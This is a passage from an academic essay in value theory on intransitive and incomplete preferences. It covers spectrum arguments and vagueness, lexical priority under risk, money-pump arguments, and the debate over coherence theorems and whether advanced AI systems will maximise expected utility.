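When every option is worse than some other option, there is no best one to pick. Suppose someone judges two years of torture better than a much longer period of moderate pain, the moderate pain better than a vastly longer period of hangnail pain, and the hangnail pain better than the torture. Sen's rule permits an option only if no other option is better, so it permits none of the three.

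Comparing two options at a time and discarding the worse one doesn't help either. Temkin notes that people often choose this way, for example when they narrow seven cars down to one in six comparisons. With the three pains, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. If the person compares torture with moderate pain first, torture wins but then loses to hangnail pain. If they compare moderate pain with hangnail pain first, moderate pain wins but then loses to torture. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that the question of which option on a spectrum is best overall has several possible answers, and that these don't depend on whether transitivity holds.

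A lottery can also provide an answer if f measures how much better one option is than another. Suppose the torture is better than the moderate pain by 1, the moderate pain is better than the hangnail pain by 1, and the hangnail pain is better than the torture by 4. Take a lottery with a 1/6 chance of torture, a 2/3 chance of moderate pain and a 1/6 chance of hangnail pain. We compare it with certain torture by averaging f over the lottery's outcomes. The moderate pain contributes 2/3 × (−1) and the hangnail pain contributes 1/6 × 4, so the average is zero. The averages against the other two pains are also zero, so none of the three pains, and no other lottery over them, is better than this lottery.

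Such a lottery exists for any finite set of options. We can treat f as the payoff in a game where two players each choose an option and one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that each player has a way of choosing at random that doesn't lose on average, whatever the other does. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option with probability one third.

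The lottery requires more than a ranking, because the person must measure the strength of each preference and be willing to average those strengths. It also gives no guidance after the draw. Someone who draws the moderate pain will still judge the torture better, so they have to accept the result without choosing again. The lottery also carries a 1/6 chance of torture, even though the person could have hangnail pain for certain. People who gave up transitivity because they were sure that torture is worse than any amount of hangnail pain may find that risk hard to accept.

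## Whether the spectrum argument rests on vagueness

Lexical priority, incomparability and cyclic value each avoid the spectrum argument's conclusion by giving up something that seemed secure. A more conservative response is that the argument goes wrong in the same way as the Sorites argument. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain. Pummer considers this comparison one of the most popular objections to spectrum arguments, and Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, gives the most careful defence of it.

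### How the two arguments differ

In Thomas's standard Sorites, 1,000 people stand in a line, each a millimetre shorter than the one before. The first is 2.5 metres tall and the last is about 1.5 metres. A millimetre can't make the difference between being tall and not being tall, so the second person is tall, and so is the third, and so on down to the last. The argument fails because "tall" is vague. It has borderline cases, and nobody can find the height at which it stops applying.

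Parfit and Rachels deny that this has any bearing on the spectrum argument, because each pain in the spectrum is supposed to be worse than the one before, whereas a step in a Sorites is supposed to make no difference, since both neighbours are tall. Temkin adds that the spectrum runs in the wrong direction. The people in the line get shorter, so they move towards not being tall. The pains are supposed to get worse, yet the last one is supposed not to be worse than torture, as if a line of people got taller until one of them wasn't tall.

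The spectrum argument also trades one quantity for another, but a Sorites can do that too. Imagine a head with 100,000 hairs, each 10 centimetres long. Each step shortens every hair by a tenth of a millimetre and adds 100 hairs. No step seems to turn a full head of hair into something less, because nobody could see the lost length and the extra hairs appear to make up for it. After 999 steps, the head has 199,900 hairs, each a tenth of a millimetre long, and looks shaved.

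### Thomas's counterexample

Thomas answers the other objections by constructing a spectrum argument that is clearly a Sorites. He uses pleasures instead of pains, and says one pleasure "outdoes" another if its intensity adds up to a larger total and it contains no less ecstatic time.

Suppose pleasures range in intensity from 109 (ecstatic) down to 10 (barely noticeable). The first pleasure lasts one hour at 109, and each later one is one point less intense than the one before and lasts twice as long. The second therefore lasts two hours at 108. It outdoes the first because it has a greater total intensity (216 against 109) and more ecstatic hours (two against one). Further down the series, where neither of two neighbouring pleasures is ecstatic, the longer one still outdoes the shorter one because they tie at zero ecstatic hours and the longer one has the greater total.

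A step can fail only if one intensity is ecstatic and the next lower one isn't. In that case, no pleasure at the lower intensity, however long, contains even a minute of ecstasy. So the claim that every pleasure is outdone by some pleasure at the next lower intensity amounts to the claim that a one-point drop in intensity never takes a pleasure from ecstatic to not ecstatic. This second claim is the main premise of a Sorites about the word "ecstatic".

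This argument has all the features that were supposed to set spectrum arguments apart. "Outdoes" is transitive, nothing outdoes itself, and more time can make up for less intensity. Each step claims a difference between neighbours, as Parfit and Rachels require. If every step is correct, a barely noticeable pleasure lasting 2^99 hours outdoes an hour of ecstasy, which is absurd. The argument fails only because "ecstatic" is vague, so these features can't show that vagueness is irrelevant to spectrum arguments.

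### A boundary with no definite place

Thomas uses supervaluationism, a popular theory of vagueness, to explain what goes wrong. In this theory, a sharpening is an acceptable way of making a vague word precise. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate otherwise.

Suppose there are 20 acceptable sharpenings of "ecstatic", which set the lowest ecstatic intensity at 61, 62 and so on up to 80. An intensity of 90 is ecstatic on all of them and an intensity of 40 on none. An intensity of 70 is ecstatic on ten, so whether it is ecstatic is indeterminate. It is true that there is a lowest ecstatic intensity, because every sharpening has one. But it isn't true of any particular intensity that it is the lowest, because none is the lowest on every sharpening.

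This explains why the steps are so persuasive. The step from 70 to 69, for example, fails only on the sharpening that puts the boundary at 70 and holds on the other 19, so it is nearly true, as is every other doubtful step. A conclusion that relies on two doubtful steps still holds on at least 18 sharpenings, but one that relies on all 20 may hold on none.

Temkin's objection about direction also has an answer. The pleasure at 80 outdoes the original hour of ecstasy on all 20 sharpenings, the pleasure at 70 does so on 10 of them, and the pleasure at 60 on none. The series therefore moves gradually towards pleasures that don't outdo the original hour, even though no pleasure determinately outdoes the next.

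### The Sorites inside every spectrum argument

Thomas also shows how to extract a Sorites from any spectrum argument. In the pain series, an intensity is "potent" if enough pain at that intensity is worse than two years of torture. The premises are that the intensity just below torture is potent and that any intensity slightly below a potent one is also potent. It follows that hangnail pain is potent. Each step is supposed to make no difference to whether an intensity is potent, so Parfit's objection doesn't apply.

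The middle claim is essentially Tradeoffs*, which Pummer used to restate the spectrum argument without transitivity. So the version of the argument that works best against people who reject transitivity also looks most like a Sorites.

Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, denies that Temkin's argument is a Sorites. In the middle of a Sorites about heaps, the only reason to call something a heap is that its neighbour was one. Asgeirsson thinks people have a separate reason to accept each step in the argument about pains, because welfare matters and each new pain seems to reduce it. But the steps in Thomas's argument also seem to have separate support. Anyone can check that the total intensity has risen and that the two neighbours feel equally ecstatic, yet on every sharpening one of the steps fails.

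A stronger objection is that more depends on this boundary than on the boundary of "tall". Very little follows from counting a person of 1.80 metres as tall and a person of 1.799 metres as not tall. But if torture is worse than any amount of hangnail pain, every complete and transitive sharpening of "worse" has a break between neighbouring outcomes, where a barely perceptible drop in intensity matters more than any increase in duration. Pummer objects to any such break, so varying its location between sharpenings doesn't answer his objection.

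Thomas suggests that people should perhaps treat nearly true claims almost as they treat true ones, for example by being highly confident of them. Someone who did so would never treat two neighbouring pains as differently as a single sharpening does. This makes lexical priority easier to accept, but a critic can still ask why even one acceptable sharpening should give such a small difference so much importance.

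### Degrees of truth

Some philosophers give statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of asking what holds on every sharpening. For example, it might be 0.8 true that one harm is at least as bad as another. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, asks whether, in such a logic, a lexical view still implies a break between neighbours. He doesn't assume that the degrees come from vagueness.

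The answer depends on what transitivity means when premises are only partly true. Suppose the claims "A is at least as bad as B" and "B is at least as bad as C" are each true to degree 0.8. Three of the rules Knutsson considers set different minimum degrees of truth for "A is at least as bad as C". The last column of the table shows what each rule, combined with a form of completeness, implies for the view that enough of the worst harm on a list is worse than any amount of the mildest.

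| Minimum degree for A and C | In the example | Consequence for the lexical view |
|---|---|---|
| The lower of the two degrees | 0.8 | Some break between neighbours is at least as true as the view itself |
| The product of the two degrees | 0.64 | If the view is fully true, so is some break; if it is only mostly true, every break may be less true |
| The sum of the two degrees, minus one | 0.6 | Even if the view is fully true, no break has to be |

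Knutsson finds most of the stricter rules hard to believe. Suppose it is half true that 100 migraines are at least as bad as 100 toothaches, and half true that 100 toothaches are at least as bad as 101 migraines. Under the strictest rule in the table, it is then at least half true that 100 migraines are at least as bad as 101 migraines, but that claim is plainly false. Under the product rule, the claim is at least a quarter true. Only the last rule allows it to be completely false.

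A critic of lexical views could apply the product rule only to three different kinds of harm, which excludes the migraine case. Knutsson considers this the critic's most promising option. A defender can still say that the lexical view is only mostly true. In one of Knutsson's models with three harms, the claim that enough of the worst harm is worse than any amount of the mildest is true to degree 0.7, while the corresponding claim about each pair of neighbours is true only to degree 0.5. He leaves open whether, on a long list of harms, the claim about some pair of neighbours would have to be true to an implausibly high degree.

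### Is incomparability a kind of vagueness?

If "better" is vague, apparent incomparability may just be vagueness about which option is better. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues for this view by comparing one fixed option with a graded series of others. Stonehenge, for example, seems less impressive than St Peter's in Rome and more impressive than a village chapel, but it has no clear ranking against some churches in between.

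The choice between law and music has the same structure. The musical career stays fixed while the lawyer's salary varies. If a point of fulfilment is worth between $5,000 and $15,000 a year, the musical career is better at every rate when the lawyer earns less than $70,000, and the legal career is better at every rate above $130,000. Between those salaries, which career is better depends on the rate. Someone who believes in incomparability holds that it is then false that law is better and false that music is better, while Broome holds that neither claim is true or false.

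His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Broome defends it with a story about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. In the story, the next suburb must be named after either Exe or Wye. It is false that Wye is the greater Australian, but not false that Exe is. The suburb should clearly be named after Exe, and Broome thinks this could not be so clear unless Exe were the greater Australian.

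Suppose that law and music are incomparable when the lawyer earns $100,000, and that the upper edge of the zone of incomparability is vague, so that at $130,000 it is neither true nor false that law is better. At $100,000 it is false that music is better, and a higher salary for the lawyer can't make it true. By the collapsing principle, law is therefore better at $130,000, which contradicts the assumption of vagueness. So a zone of incomparability would need sharp edges. Broome finds such edges incredible and concludes that the whole zone is vague.

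On this view, each exchange rate is a sharpening of "better". The careers have a ranking at every rate, so it is true that one is better or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. The same set of utility functions can therefore represent either incomparability or vagueness. Broome accepts as the lesser evil that his own view still has a sharp line between salaries at which it is true that law is better and salaries at which this is indeterminate.

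Erik Carlson offered a counterexample to the collapsing principle. Two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are equally good in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf is the better speaker. If it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth, although Beth is definitely not better than Alf. Rabinowicz finds this convincing, but points out that the case leaves open whether Alf is better than Beth or equally good. To defend incomparability, one needs a case that leaves open whether one thing is better than another or incomparable with it.

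He finds one in population ethics. Suppose that adding a person whose welfare falls within a certain range makes the world neither better nor worse, and that the top of this range is vague. Adding a person whose welfare is near the top definitely doesn't make the world worse, but it is indeterminate whether it makes the world better or incomparable with what it was before. In reply to such cases, Broome doubts that it can be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to value at all.

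Rabinowicz also shows that his model of permissible preferences can include vagueness. In the career example, it might be definite that every rate from $5,000 to $15,000 is permissible but indeterminate whether $16,000 is. With a salary of $100,000, law and music are then definitely incomparable. With a salary of $133,000, law is better if $15,000 is the highest permissible rate, and incomparable with music if $16,000 is permissible too. Incomparability and vagueness can therefore coexist, unless Broome has a better argument for his principle.

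In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson accepts the counterexamples to the collapsing principle and defends Broome's conclusion without it. Exchange rates are vague even when they don't involve value. If a man loses 50 hairs, nobody can say exactly how much thicker the others must become to leave him as bald as before. Words of praise and blame inherit such vagueness. Suppose a pauper, a merchant and a king each give £5 a month to charity. The king is stingy and the pauper isn't. If it is indeterminate whether the merchant is rich, it is also indeterminate whether he is stingy. Because this vagueness exists anyway and produces the same hard choices as incomparability would, Elson sees no reason to posit incomparability as well. This is a good argument from simplicity, but as Elson acknowledges, it doesn't prove that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist.

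### The chain from Michelangelo to Mozart

Vagueness also threatens Chang's main argument for parity, which assumes that if a sculptor is comparable with Mozart, a slight change to the sculptor can't make them incomparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares this premise with the claim that one more pound can't make a poor person rich. If "comparable with Mozart" has a vague boundary, the premise would seem compelling even though it leads to a false conclusion.

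Chang replied to the charge of vagueness by arguing that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson answers that they could be definitely incomparable while sculptors further down the series are borderline cases of "comparable". If the boundary between comparable and incomparable is sharp, Chang's premise is just a denial that the boundary exists, and the series of sculptors adds nothing to the argument. Asgeirsson agrees that the argument fails for the same reason as a Sorites. The grounds for calling a sculptor comparable with Mozart get weaker as the sculptors get better, until only the previous step supports the claim. These objections don't rule out parity.

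### What vagueness leaves undecided

Everyone agrees that a person of 1.5 metres isn't tall, so everyone knows that a Sorites argument that they are tall has gone wrong somewhere. But people disagree about whether enough hangnail pain is worse than torture. Thomas assumes for the sake of discussion that such conclusions are unacceptable, then explains how the argument for them could fail. Someone who accepts the conclusion doesn't need that explanation. Defenders of lexical priority or incomparability can therefore appeal to vagueness to answer the objection that their view needs a sharp, arbitrary line, but this is no reason to believe either view.

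It also doesn't remove the need to draw a line in practice. Asgeirsson describes an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which a rule requires defendants to be tried "within a reasonable time". If a series of identical defendants have each waited one day longer than the last, the courts must at some point try one and dismiss the charges against the next. Endicott adds that a precise time limit can be arbitrary too, because it may ignore the reasons for having the rule.

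A developer who gives severe injuries lexical priority over minor ones has to decide which injuries an AI system should count as severe. Grading the borderline cases still leaves a sharp line. Suppose an injury is severe under only one of 20 acceptable precise definitions, and the system counts it as one twentieth of a severe injury. In a lexical ranking, that twentieth still outranks any number of minor injuries, so grading only moves the line to the mildest injury that any acceptable definition counts as severe.

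## How each view handles risk and sequences of choices

The torture and hangnail cases involve a single choice between outcomes that are certain. Real choices usually carry risks and come one after another. Risk is mainly a problem for lexical priority, while sequences of choices are a problem for cyclic or incomplete preferences.

### When every act carries some risk

In the forum debate about classes of harms, one critic argued that a lexical ranking stops being useful once outcomes are uncertain. If people cared infinitely more about not dying in a car crash than about reaching their destination, they would never drive, because every trip has a small chance of ending in a fatal crash.

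Smith works through a similar case in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. A friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. If deaths take priority over headaches, the drive has an expected value of (−0.0000001, 0) and staying home has a value of (0, −1), so staying home ranks higher. Staying home would still rank higher if the painkillers were for a billion people.

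Staying at home also carries a risk of death, from fires and kitchen accidents, so the decision becomes a comparison between two risks of death. The headache matters only if those risks are exactly equal, which almost never happens. Even when they look equal, a person with this ranking has more reason to search for a tiny difference between them than to decide based on the headache.

A defender of the ranking replied that people can't detect such differences in most everyday choices. Eating granola instead of cereal may slightly change the chance that the universe is destroyed, but nobody can tell which way, and the time is better spent on decisions with larger effects. The critic answered that the granola's maker might belong to a company with interests in oil, which would link breakfast to climate change, and that anyone who took the ranking seriously would have to choose based on such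 links, however weak. The defender accepted this and didn't mind if, in practice, the ranking worked like a single scale for the most severe harms.

This is a large concession, because if only the first entry ever affects the choice, the ranking leads to the same choices as a single number that counts deaths and ignores headaches. The ranking also makes ordinary choices depend on differences in probability that people can rarely estimate.

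For some decisions this sensitivity is an advantage. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a decision-theoretic version of the Precautionary Principle, a rule for severe harms such as catastrophic climate change. A policymaker may well want a slightly lower risk of catastrophe to outrank any ordinary benefit. But it is hard to limit the priority to such decisions, because almost every act changes the risk a little.

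### How much risk to accept

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that no rule about acceptable risk solves the problem. Suppose that punishing an innocent person is worse than any loss of ordinary benefits. If courts may not take any risk of punishing an innocent person, they can never punish anyone. If the priority applies only when a defendant is certainly innocent, it will hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 5% chance of innocence, below which the benefits of punishment can justify the risk.

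A threshold leads to conflicting judgments when risks add up. Suppose two unrelated defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent. Convicting either one is acceptable, whether or not the court convicts the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so convicting both is unacceptable. A priority in favour of some good has the same problem. Suppose creating an artistic masterpiece outranks any amount of poverty relief. Two struggling artists may each have slightly too low a chance of producing one to deserve a grant, but if a donor supports both, the chance that at least one succeeds would pass the threshold.

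A defender of the threshold could apply it to a whole series of acts, so that the first conviction uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer answers that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if each convicted person had only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being innocent, a million convictions would include about 50 innocent people. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If jurors count only their own convictions, the proof they need in one trial depends on what they decided in earlier ones.

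Another version limits the risk to each individual rather than the total risk. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who has several ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it would take. With a limit of 10%, the soldier may not shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. But the soldier may fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, because nobody's risk exceeds 10%. This is a decisive objection to limiting risk person by person.

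Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, hoping that people can be certain of their own intentions. But someone who intends to harm a particular person may be unsure whether that person is innocent, so these absolutists must still decide how probable innocence has to be for the prohibition to apply.

Huemer concludes that every harm should have a finite weight. A probability p of the harm then counts p times as much as the harm itself. This is consistent, but anyone who thinks that curing one headache justifies a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone must hold that a death is no worse than 10 million headaches. Defenders of lexical priority will dislike this consequence.

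### Ignoring the smallest risks

Lee-Stronach (2017) argues in *Moral priorities under risk* that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. As Smith describes the proposal, people should ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, they would ignore the risk of death from the drive to the pharmacy, so the choice would depend on the headache. Deaths would still take priority whenever the risk is larger.

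However, a person can make a risk look smaller by dividing it up. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of which are poisonous while the rest cure headaches. The chance of handing a friend a poisonous pill is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold. But the chance of handing over any particular poisonous pill is 1 in 10 million, which is below it, so someone who treats each poisonous pill as a separate outcome can ignore all ten.

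If every harmless pill is a separate outcome too, all 10 million outcomes fall below the threshold, and none is left to base a decision on. Lee-Stronach prevents this by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which act is ranked best.

Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a working car would need one, such as a sudden brake failure. Drawing a poisonous pill at random from a pile that contains some wouldn't, and neither would drawing any particular poisonous pill. Whether a risk can be ignored therefore doesn't depend on how finely one divides the outcomes.

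But this solution treats equal chances of death differently. If one pill in the 10 million is poisonous, handing over a pill picked at random is as likely to kill someone as the drive is. It is hard to see why the risk from the drive should be ignored while the risk from the pill outweighs any number of headaches.

Ignoring small risks also lets them accumulate. If 50 million people each make such a drive every day, about five drives a day will kill someone, even though each driver was entitled to ignore the risk. A single AI system would have this problem if it made the same choice for many users.

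A participant in the forum debate suggested using infinitely small probabilities. If a catastrophe has the infinite negative value −ω, a probability of 1/ω gives it an expected value of −1, which an ordinary benefit can outweigh. This might deal with far-fetched possibilities, such as eating breakfast causing the destruction of the universe. It doesn't help with driving, because the chance of a fatal crash is an ordinary number that people can estimate from accident records. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) stays within ordinary expected utility theory, which can imitate lexical priority by capping the total harm from headaches.

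### What slack costs

A developer can also let lower-priority values affect the choice by adding slack, a tolerance within which options count as tied on the higher-priority value. For example, a system that ranks safety above usefulness might treat two options as equally safe if their safety scores differ by no more than 0.1.

| Option | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 3 |
| B | 0.06 | 2 |
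| C | 0.12 | 1 |

A beats B because they tie on safety and A is more useful. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because C is safer by 0.12, which is too large a difference to ignore. Adding slack has therefore made the preferences cyclic, although the ranking was transitive without it.

Measuring slack from the safest available option gives a definite choice. When all three options are available, C is the safest, A is more than 0.1 below it, and the system chooses B because B is more useful than C. If C is removed, B becomes the safest option, A is within 0.1 of it, and the system chooses A. Someone who controls which options are available can therefore move the system from B to the less safe A by removing C, which it wasn't going to choose.

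The system can also lose safety one step at a time. If it has C and someone offers it B, it will switch. If C then disappears and someone offers it A, it will switch again. Each switch lowers safety by only 0.06, which is within the tolerance, but together they lower it by 0.12, which exceeds it. A longer series of options could reduce safety by any amount.

A developer could instead divide the safety scale into fixed bands, each 0.1 wide, and treat scores in the same band as tied. A and B are in one band and C is in the next, so the order is always C, A, B. This removes the circle and the dependence on the menu. But an option with a safety score of 0.101 beats one with a score of 0.099, no matter how useful the second is. Risks that are each too small to change an option's band can also combine to push it into a lower one, which is Huemer's objection to thresholds again.

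### Gambles between incomparable options

A set of utility functions avoids the trouble with tiny risks if each function gives every harm a finite weight. But incomparable outcomes raise another question about gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains an offer of a legal career and which contains an offer of a musical one. Someone then adds $10 a year to the offer in the left envelope.

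However the coin lands, the left envelope contains one career plus $10 and the right envelope contains the other career. Neither outcome is better, so it may seem reasonable to take either envelope. But each envelope is equally likely to contain either career, and only the left one adds $10.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational person must prefer the left envelope in such cases. Someone who compares expected utilities across the whole set will also prefer it, because it is worth $10 more at every exchange rate between money and fulfilment.

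### Pumping money from a circle

A money pump is a series of trades, each allowed by a person's preferences, that leaves them with something they like less than what they started with. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example from 1955. A professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the more senior job in each pair has more prestige and pays only slightly less. But the professor prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

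The professor pays the dean a $20 bribe to replace contract A with C, another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. These preferences have the same structure as slack, because the professor chooses by prestige when two salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart.

A professor who knows about all three trades in advance can avoid this loss. They can predict that they would make the last trade, so switching from C to B would lead back to A with less money. They prefer C to that outcome, so they stop at C.

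Gustafsson therefore describes a money pump that also works on people who plan ahead. The professor starts with A, and the dean announces every offer in advance. The professor can first pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If they refuse, they can switch to B and end the meeting. If they refuse that too, they choose between C and A.

At the last stage, the professor would take C. At the second stage, they would therefore choose B over C. So the first stage is in effect a choice between B and A with $20 less, and the professor pays. Yet they could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. The professor can lose more than $1,000,000 in the same way over a longer series of offers. To avoid paying, the professor must act against one of their preferences at some stage.

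This is a strong argument against choosing by cyclic preferences, but it doesn't prove that "better than" is transitive. A person can believe that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and still refuse to pay. They then need another way of choosing, because the dean can exploit them if they always take the better of two options.

Nobody can pump money in this way from a person with a strict lexical ranking, because the ranking puts all outcomes and gambles in one order. A person who only makes trades that move up that order can't finish below where they started. Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. He finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump for continuity, the one axiom that a lexical ranking violates. Adding slack removes this protection. If someone made a system with the scores above the same three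 offers as the professor, it would accept a version of A with a usefulness of 2.9 when it could have kept the original.

### Swapping between incomparable options

Preferences with gaps can lead to a similar loss even if they aren't circular. Suppose someone has a legal career that pays $100,010 a year and finds a musical career incomparable with it. They swap law for music, because music isn't worse. They then swap music for a legal career that pays $100,000, because that isn't worse than music either. They end up in the job they started with, earning $10 a year less.

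Chang described a pump of this form in 1997. Unlike the professor, the person has no preference that requires either swap, so they could have kept the first job or stayed with music after the first swap. Gustafsson accepts that the pump therefore doesn't reliably exploit anyone, and looks for one that works every time.

Gustafsson's argument starts from the claim that making both swaps is irrational. The second swap can't be the mistake, because by then the choice is only between music and the $100,000 legal career, and neither is better. So the first swap must be the mistake. It is a mistake even if the person then stays with music, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what happens later. Gustafsson concludes that people with incomplete preferences should keep what they have if swapping it might lead to a worse version of it and couldn't lead to anything better.

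That precaution makes a reliable pump possible. Suppose that the person starts with a legal career at $100,000 and knows that they will face these choices:

- **Stage 1:** take law at $99,990 and stop, or go on.
- **Stage 2:** take law at $99,980 and stop, or go on.
- **Stage 3:** take music at $40,000 and stop, or go on.
- **Stage 4:** choose between law at $100,000 and music at $39,990.

At stage 4, the person might take either career, because the two are incomparable. Going on from stage 3 could therefore lead to music at $39,990 and couldn't lead to anything better than music at $40,000, so they would stop at stage 3. At stage 2, they would then be choosing between law at $99,980 and music at $40,000, and might take either. Going on from stage 1 could therefore lead to law at $99,980 and couldn't lead to anything better than law at $99,990, so they stop at stage 1 and accept $99,990,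 although they could have kept $100,000 by going on at every stage.

The precaution is the weakest part of this argument. The person could go on to stage 4 and take the legal career at $100,000 without going against their preferences at any step. They lose $10 only because they guard against a choice they are free not to make.

### The debate over coherence theorems

This dispute matters for predictions about AI. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another available plan. They infer that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

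Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that none of the theorems people cite states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding bad plans with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley is right that none of these results rules out incomparability.

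Money-pump arguments might do so, but they depend on further assumptions. Thornley suggests that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Someone following this policy who gave up law at $100,010 for music would then refuse to go back to law at $100,000. They lose nothing by their own standards, because music isn't worse than law at $100,000.

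The policy works if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up an option only if the next choice can lead to something that isn't worse. It can then choose that result, or something it prefers to it, without breaking the policy.

Gustafsson argues that options a person has already turned down are sunk costs. Suppose two people with the same preferences must choose between law at $100,000 and music, and only one of them previously turned down law at $100,010. It seems odd that this person may not now choose law when the other may. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that rationality requires people to remember what they turned down. But Thornley is asking how advanced AI systems will behave. An agent can use its past choices to decide when its preferences don't settle a choice. Gustafsson's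 argument shows that cautious agents who disregard the past can lose money, but it gives little reason to expect that AI systems will disregard it.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent that finds some outcomes incomparable. His argument against cycles of strict preferences doesn't assume completeness, so such an agent still has to avoid those cycles.

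### What the policy costs

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a formal rule. The agent first finds the available plans that its current preferences allow, then picks any of these that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that plans ahead this way never follows a plan worse than another it could have followed, even when outcomes are uncertain. The proof requires only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one, not that preferences are transitive.

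Thornley's policy can fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose someone turns down a law job paying $100,010 for a career in music, the music career falls through, and the only jobs left are law jobs paying $100,000 and $99,990. Both are worse than the job they turned down, so the policy, taken literally, forbids both. Petersen's rule uses the past only to choose among options that the agent's preferences already allow, so it doesn't force the agent to act against those preferences.

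Any such rule requires the agent to keep a record of what it turned down, so an observer who knows only its preferences and current options can't always predict its choice. If the agent loses that record, or someone changes it, the agent could lose money through the same swaps as before.

The policy can also make an agent act as though it had fewer gaps in its preferences. At the exchange rates in the earlier example, a musical career at $40,000 is incomparable with a legal career at any salary from $70,000 to $130,000. If an agent turns down law at $129,000 for music, the policy requires it to choose music over law at any lower salary, so it behaves as though it preferred music across almost the whole range. Petersen uses the term "trammelling concern" for the worry that such agents will end up acting as if their preferences were complete.

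Petersen replies that an agent that knows its possible choices in advance is only carrying out a plan it was free to pick or reject. If a mule that can't compare hay with water walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't mean that the mule prefers hay. When options appear that the agent had never considered, some gaps in its preferences can close, but Petersen proves that some always remain.

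A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal "frontloads all the trammelling", because the gaps close as soon as the agent picks its first plan. This is a fair description of the rule, but whether it is a problem depends on what a developer wants from incomplete preferences. An agent that follows the rule can choose freely between plans at the beginning, but may not be able to at every later stage, even between outcomes that its preferences don't rank.

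Other critics doubted that advanced systems would have lasting gaps in their preferences. One expected a capable system to think further about any important pair of options until it judged one more valuable than the other. Another argued that anyone who can build an agent that follows Petersen's rule can just as easily build one with complete preferences, which doesn't need the rule. Neither point shows that an agent with gaps must lose money, but both are reasons to think that incomplete preferences won't appear or last unless developers deliberately design for them.

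## What comparisons by people and language models show

A choice between two options always produces an answer, which makes gaps in preferences hard to observe. Someone who picks A over B may prefer A, be indifferent, find the two incomparable or have made a mistake. Researchers have therefore looked for questions that people would answer differently in each of these four cases.

### Letting people avoid the choice

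In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences complete?* (2006), participants came to two sessions. In the first, they could choose between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely prizes, or give up a small bonus to postpone the choice until the second. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that this cost separates indecision from indifference, because an indifferent person would choose either option at once and keep the bonus. The experiment applies the small-improvement argument. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found significant indecision, and about as much for riskier lotteries as for safer ones.

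Cettolin and Riedl (2015) object in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that this result shows incomplete preferences only if people postpone the choice because they are indecisive. Someone with complete preferences might also pay to wait, for example because they will soon know whether they need the money.

In their own experiment, 55 students at Maastricht University made 21 choices between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of their own colour paid €15. The students knew the mix in Urn A, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next. They didn't know the mix in Urn B, which stayed the same. They could also let a random device pick the urn, as if by coin toss.

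Someone who values Urn B the same as a 40% chance of winning should be indifferent only when Urn A also offers 40%. Someone who thinks only that the chance in Urn B lies between 33% and 47% may be unable to rank the urns when Urn A offers 35%, 40% or 45%. A person with complete preferences should therefore choose the coin toss at most once, while a person with incomplete preferences may choose it several times. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 students who had made plainly inferior choices. Of the other 35, 48% used the coin at least twice.

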